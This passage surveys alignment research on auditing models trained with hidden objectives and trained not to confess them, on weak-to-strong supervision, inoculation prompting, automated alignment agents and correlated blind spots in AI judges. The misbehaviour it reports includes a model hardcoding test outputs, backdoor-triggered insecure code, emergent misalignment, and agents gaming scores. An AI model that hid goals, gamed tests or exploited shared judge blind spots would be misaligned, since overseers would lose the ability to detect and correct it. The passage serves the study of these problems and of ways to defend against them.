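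This method works without access to the model's internal activations or an example of the model misbehaving, but it needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. It therefore can't reveal a cue that both versions rely on. In the main tests, the judge that decided which words were relevant also had a description of what the model had learned. A real auditor would have to recognize the important words without that description.

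### How often do auditors find it?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, partly because human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made 10 guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

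| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied passages of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that steers the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools got the model to produce many different kinds of text, without looking inside it. Tools that looked inside helped only with some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse when it used these tools.

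The success rate was lowest, averaging 22.2% across all tools, for models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. They may be the better guide to proxy goals, because an agent also acquires a proxy goal through behaviour, by being rewarded for what it does, rather than by reading a description of the goal.

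Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could see a clue without understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating. In other cases clues did help. The agent found a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the tools that worked from outside the model raised this to 15.

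This is a problem for SHIFT on larger models. In the task with professors and nurses, a person only had to notice that a feature concerned gender, but the relevant feature for an unknown proxy goal might look as harmless as the format of a programming problem.

The success rates may overestimate or underestimate performance on real systems. The agent was told that there was something to find and had 10 guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. The researchers had also planted each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which can leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually during ordinary training. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools.

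### Would anyone act on what they saw?

Even a correct finding may not persuade anyone. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that people are unlikely to take strong and costly action, such as withdrawing a model from use, on internal evidence that the model's behaviour doesn't support. For example, a probe might indicate that an action will have terrible consequences when no human can see how, even after an explanation. According to the essay, this would probably not convince the people in charge, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method.

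The SHIFT experiment fits this view in one respect. The best evidence that the 55 features were the right ones to remove is the classifier's accuracy on male nurses and female professors, which a designer facing the strict version of the problem couldn't measure. But that designer may not need to convince many people. Removing a few features from a classifier is a smaller step than withdrawing a product, so weaker evidence can justify it.

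Redwood Research also sees several uses for internal evidence that doesn't persuade everyone. Auditors could use it to find an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, as the agent in AuditBench did with its best clues. It could help explain an incident, for instance by indicating whether sabotage came from a dangerous goal. Staff who find the evidence convincing could take more precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on a particular finding.

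If researchers search hard enough for an input that exposes misalignment, they might make any model look misaligned. They could use a misalignment detector to test ways of preventing misalignment, or train a model against the detector. Redwood Research thinks a more robust detector would be more useful for this. Training against a weak one may leave the proxy goal in place, in a form the detector can't find.

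## Can knowledge from pretraining take the place of human input?

A modern language model may need less help from auditors and labellers than the earlier methods did, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they want. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of programming. A model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Its supervisor then only has to draw out what the model already represents, rather than teach it the intended goal. If this is right, pretraining gives the model an inductive bias towards the intended goal, which could lead it to learn that goal even when a proxy fits the training data equally well.

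### What pretraining adds

Lin and colleagues' impossibility result does not rule out that knowledge from pretraining could take the place of human input, because the result applies to a learner that has only the pooled data. Their two histories of the coloured digits fit the images equally well, so an ideal learner that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of shape will still have those odds after 10 million images. Pretraining can set the odds before the learner sees any of these images. If it favours the wrong feature, more of the same images won't correct it.

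Even the names of the classes can supply the missing information. If the classes are named "low" and "high", a model pretrained on text about numbers has evidence that it should use the digit's shape. If they are named "stop" and "go", it has evidence that it should use colour. Pretraining doesn't help if the names are "A" and "B".

Pretraining thus supplies a very large amount of side information, much of it produced by people. They wrote the text, and they took and sorted the photographs in ImageNet. A new last layer did much worse on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage". Their models had probably seen simple science questions much like the test questions, and so had already received human supervision before the experiment. A designer may need no new human input for a particular task because people have already contributed a great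 deal.

Pretraining can also teach the model the proxy. Human text reflects what people want, what they mistakenly believe, what they praise and what they fail to notice. A model that has learned all this could learn to give either correct answers or answers that evaluators will approve, and its knowledge of the intended goal does not determine which behavior training reinforces.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

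Burns and colleagues tested how far a model's existing knowledge can make up for bad labels. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. To measure success, they compared the large model, or student, with its weak supervisor and with a copy of itself trained on correct labels:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor)

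For example, if the supervisor has 60% accuracy, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the improvement depended on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
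| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest of the three to learning what people want. It also had the worst results, and Burns and colleagues could not explain why.

They also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In reward modelling, the students recovered 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap after extra training on the conversations without the preference labels. Some of those conversations may have included answers written by people or stronger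 models, so this could be another case of leakage.

The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as the student fitted the faulty labels more closely. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more points of the gap than continuing to the end, but finding that moment required correct labels.

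Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may make the problem look too easy. Their students had not been trained to imitate small language models, whereas future models will have been trained extensively to predict what people say, so they may copy human errors much more easily.

### When the supervisor relies on a spurious cue

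Later work supports the idea that the student's advantage comes from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained snapshots of two language models from successive stages of pretraining, 154 of one and 317 of the other, on a weaker model's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest snapshots did not surpass their supervisors, but later ones did, and accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated with further pretraining.

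Yao and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical model of this process. Their upper limit on the student's final error includes the term

2φ² / μ²

where φ is the largest systematic bias that the supervisor adds to the training signal, and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the right rule. Halving the bias reduces this term to a quarter, but collecting more labels from the same supervisor does not reduce it at all.

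A supervisor that relies on a spurious cue has this kind of bias. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied the problem with Waterbirds and three other image collections. They trained the final layer of a weaker image model on labelled pictures, then used its answers to train the final layer of a stronger one. When both models' pictures contained the same small share of exceptions, the student did better than its teacher on average. The student's advantage shrank when the researchers gave it more balanced pictures, still labelled by the biased teacher.

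A likely reason is that a biased teacher makes most of its mistakes on the exceptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it labels 95% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 60% of exceptions. If 5% of the pictures are exceptions, about 7% of the labels are wrong. If half the pictures are exceptions, 22.5% are wrong, and most of the wrong labels match the background instead of the bird. The new pictures break the link between bird and background, but the teacher still labels them by background too often.

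Liu, Dong and Lei improved the results by retraining the student on the pictures it was most confident about. They used the same loss function that Nam and colleagues had used to make a network more biased, but here it limits the harm from the teacher's wrong labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by a relative 21% on average. When the teacher was biased and the student's pictures were balanced, selecting pictures by the student's confidence tended to remove exceptions from the training data.

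Just Train Twice repeats the examples that a biased model gets wrong instead of removing them. Repeating them makes sense if their labels are correct, while removing them makes sense if the labels come from a teacher that shares the bias. A designer who doesn't know what the cue is may not know which is true of their labels.

A model can also do well on familiar data without having learned the intended preferences. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a weaker model's labels for one collection of human preference data, then tested them on other collections meant to measure the same quality. The reward models often did well on the first collection but poorly on the others.

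Le, Cao and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels moves the student's internal representations away from the broadly useful ones it learned in pretraining, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the original representations. The penalty gave the best or equal best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it didn't always work. One student trained on a collection of helpfulness judgements was 0.33 points more accurate than its teacher on that collection, 4.69 points more accurate on a second and 2.61 points less accurate on a third. A designer who tested only on the first collection would have seen only the small improvement.

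### A sentence that changes what the model learns

A designer can point out the wrong rule in words instead of relying on the model to prefer the right one. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, and leave it out when they use the model.

In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on math questions with answers in Spanish and all capital letters. After ordinary training, the model showed both habits in unrelated conversations too. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction described the capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals. The questions and answers were the same in both cases, and the two habits always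 appeared together, so only the added instruction determined which one the model kept.

In a second experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half were in French. After ordinary training, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Adding the instruction about Spanish to only the Spanish examples produced a model that reliably replied in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. A model that already expects Spanish because of the instruction doesn't have to change its general habits to fit the Spanish answers. To test whether the effect depends on what the model knows, they used an instruction that made sense only to a model that had learned an invented fact. The instruction worked only after they had taught the model that fact. The technique therefore combines two kinds of side information: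 the designer's description and the knowledge that lets the model understand it.

Tan and colleagues also applied the technique to emergent misalignment, which Casademunt and colleagues had reduced by blocking concepts. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general misbehaviour caused by three sets of training data, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One of these sets contained nothing harmful, only unusual tastes in art, music and literature. The designer therefore doesn't always need a precise description.

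But the description has to cover the relevant feature of the data. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special marker in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the marker. The model learned to misbehave whenever the marker appeared. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" largely prevented this, even though it didn't identify the marker. Instructions describing the assistant only as evil, or as being trained to behave unusually, were much less effective. In the experiments with insecure code alone, an instruction about subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

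The protection is also incomplete. After training, an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misbehaviour in a model that otherwise seemed fine.

A sentence warning against a proxy goal is hard to write when the goal is unknown. A designer who suspects that a coding agent cares only about passing tests could say so in the training instructions. A designer with no such suspicion could try a broad warning, or ask another model to list possible faults. The experiment with the marker suggests that a broad warning can work if it describes the right kind of fault, but may do little if it describes the wrong kind.

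### Automated researchers need a target

AI systems can already do much of the work of removing an unwanted behaviour once someone has described it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to design training methods for smaller models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training a model with it for about 30 minutes, and receiving the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

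The best methods reduced all ten failures the researchers studied, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each failure, the best method also improved on the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do better than the best human idea. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

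The experiment gives some evidence that models already have much of the knowledge they need. The agents could not use a stronger model to generate training data, and 74% of their methods used answers written by the model they were trying to improve. In a separate test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, selected about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

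However, people had specified all ten failures beforehand. Each agent began with a definition of the behaviour to remove and the names of the benchmarks that would measure it. The definition of reward hacking, exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants, is close to goal misgeneralization, but the benchmarks had already turned it into particular tests. The study therefore measures how well agents can fix known failures. It doesn't test whether they could discover an unknown one, as human teams had to in the audits for hidden objectives.

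Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve if a failure has no benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier generations, but this remains a proposal. Even for known failures, methods developed on a single benchmark did not work more widely, so the agents needed several human descriptions of the same problem.

### Do AI judges share the same blind spots?

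Designers could try to close this gap by having one model judge another, including in situations that no benchmark covers. But a judge trained on similar text may overlook the same things. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that both humans and AI agents miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align.

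The automated researchers show how this could arise. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, checked the code, and reviewed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), mostly attempts to get a better score by rerunning the same method. This figure excludes any cheating that the model didn't recognize.

Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models did so substantially more often when they shared a developer or an architecture, or when both were more accurate. Part of the effect may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models tend to choose those. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber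 and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the evidence did not justify that conclusion.

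A correlation of 0.21 may sound small, but it matters a good deal. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in 10% of cases, and its judge also makes a mistake in 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the judge approves a wrong answer in 1% of cases. If the correlation between model and judge is 0.21, it does so in

0.10² + 0.21 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.029

or about 2.9% of cases. The judge now misses 29% of the model's mistakes instead of 10%. This is only an illustration, since Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation between judges, not between a judge and the model it was judging.

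Adding judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges are equally variable and have an average error correlation of r, averaging their scores is as precise as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, this is about 3.5. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster automatic judges. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they put more effort into each judgement. The study can't determine why. The judges may have learned similar habits from training, read the scoring rules too literally, or lacked conventions that the human raters never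 wrote down. The human raters also sometimes disagreed with each other, so some apparent errors may not have been the judge's fault.

A designer cannot detect a fully shared error by looking for disagreement. Suppose three judges give an essay 6, 7 and 8 points. If it deserves 7, they are off by −1, 0 and 1. If it deserves 4, they are off by 2, 3 and 4. The judges disagree by the same amounts either way, so the designer can't tell from their scores alone whether the essay deserves 7 or 4.

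Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a result similar to Lin and colleagues' for models that learn from several weak supervisors, whose answers take the place of the original labels. They construct two situations in which the inputs and the supervisors' answers are identical. Training on one supervisor's answers produces a student that is better than the supervisor in the first situation and worse in the second. Without any correct labels, every method for predicting whether the student will be better or worse is wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

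A few correct labels can make a large difference. For students that learn in a simple, linear way, Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed to choose how much to trust each supervisor depends on how many comparisons between supervisors remain unsettled, not on the size of the student's representation. With ten supervisors, there are at most nine such comparisons, though settling each may take many labels if the labels are noisy. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

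The trusted examples have to include some of those mistakes, and whoever checks the examples must not be fooled in the same way. If all the judges are wrong together in 1% of cases, 100 examples chosen at random have about a 37% chance of including none of those cases.
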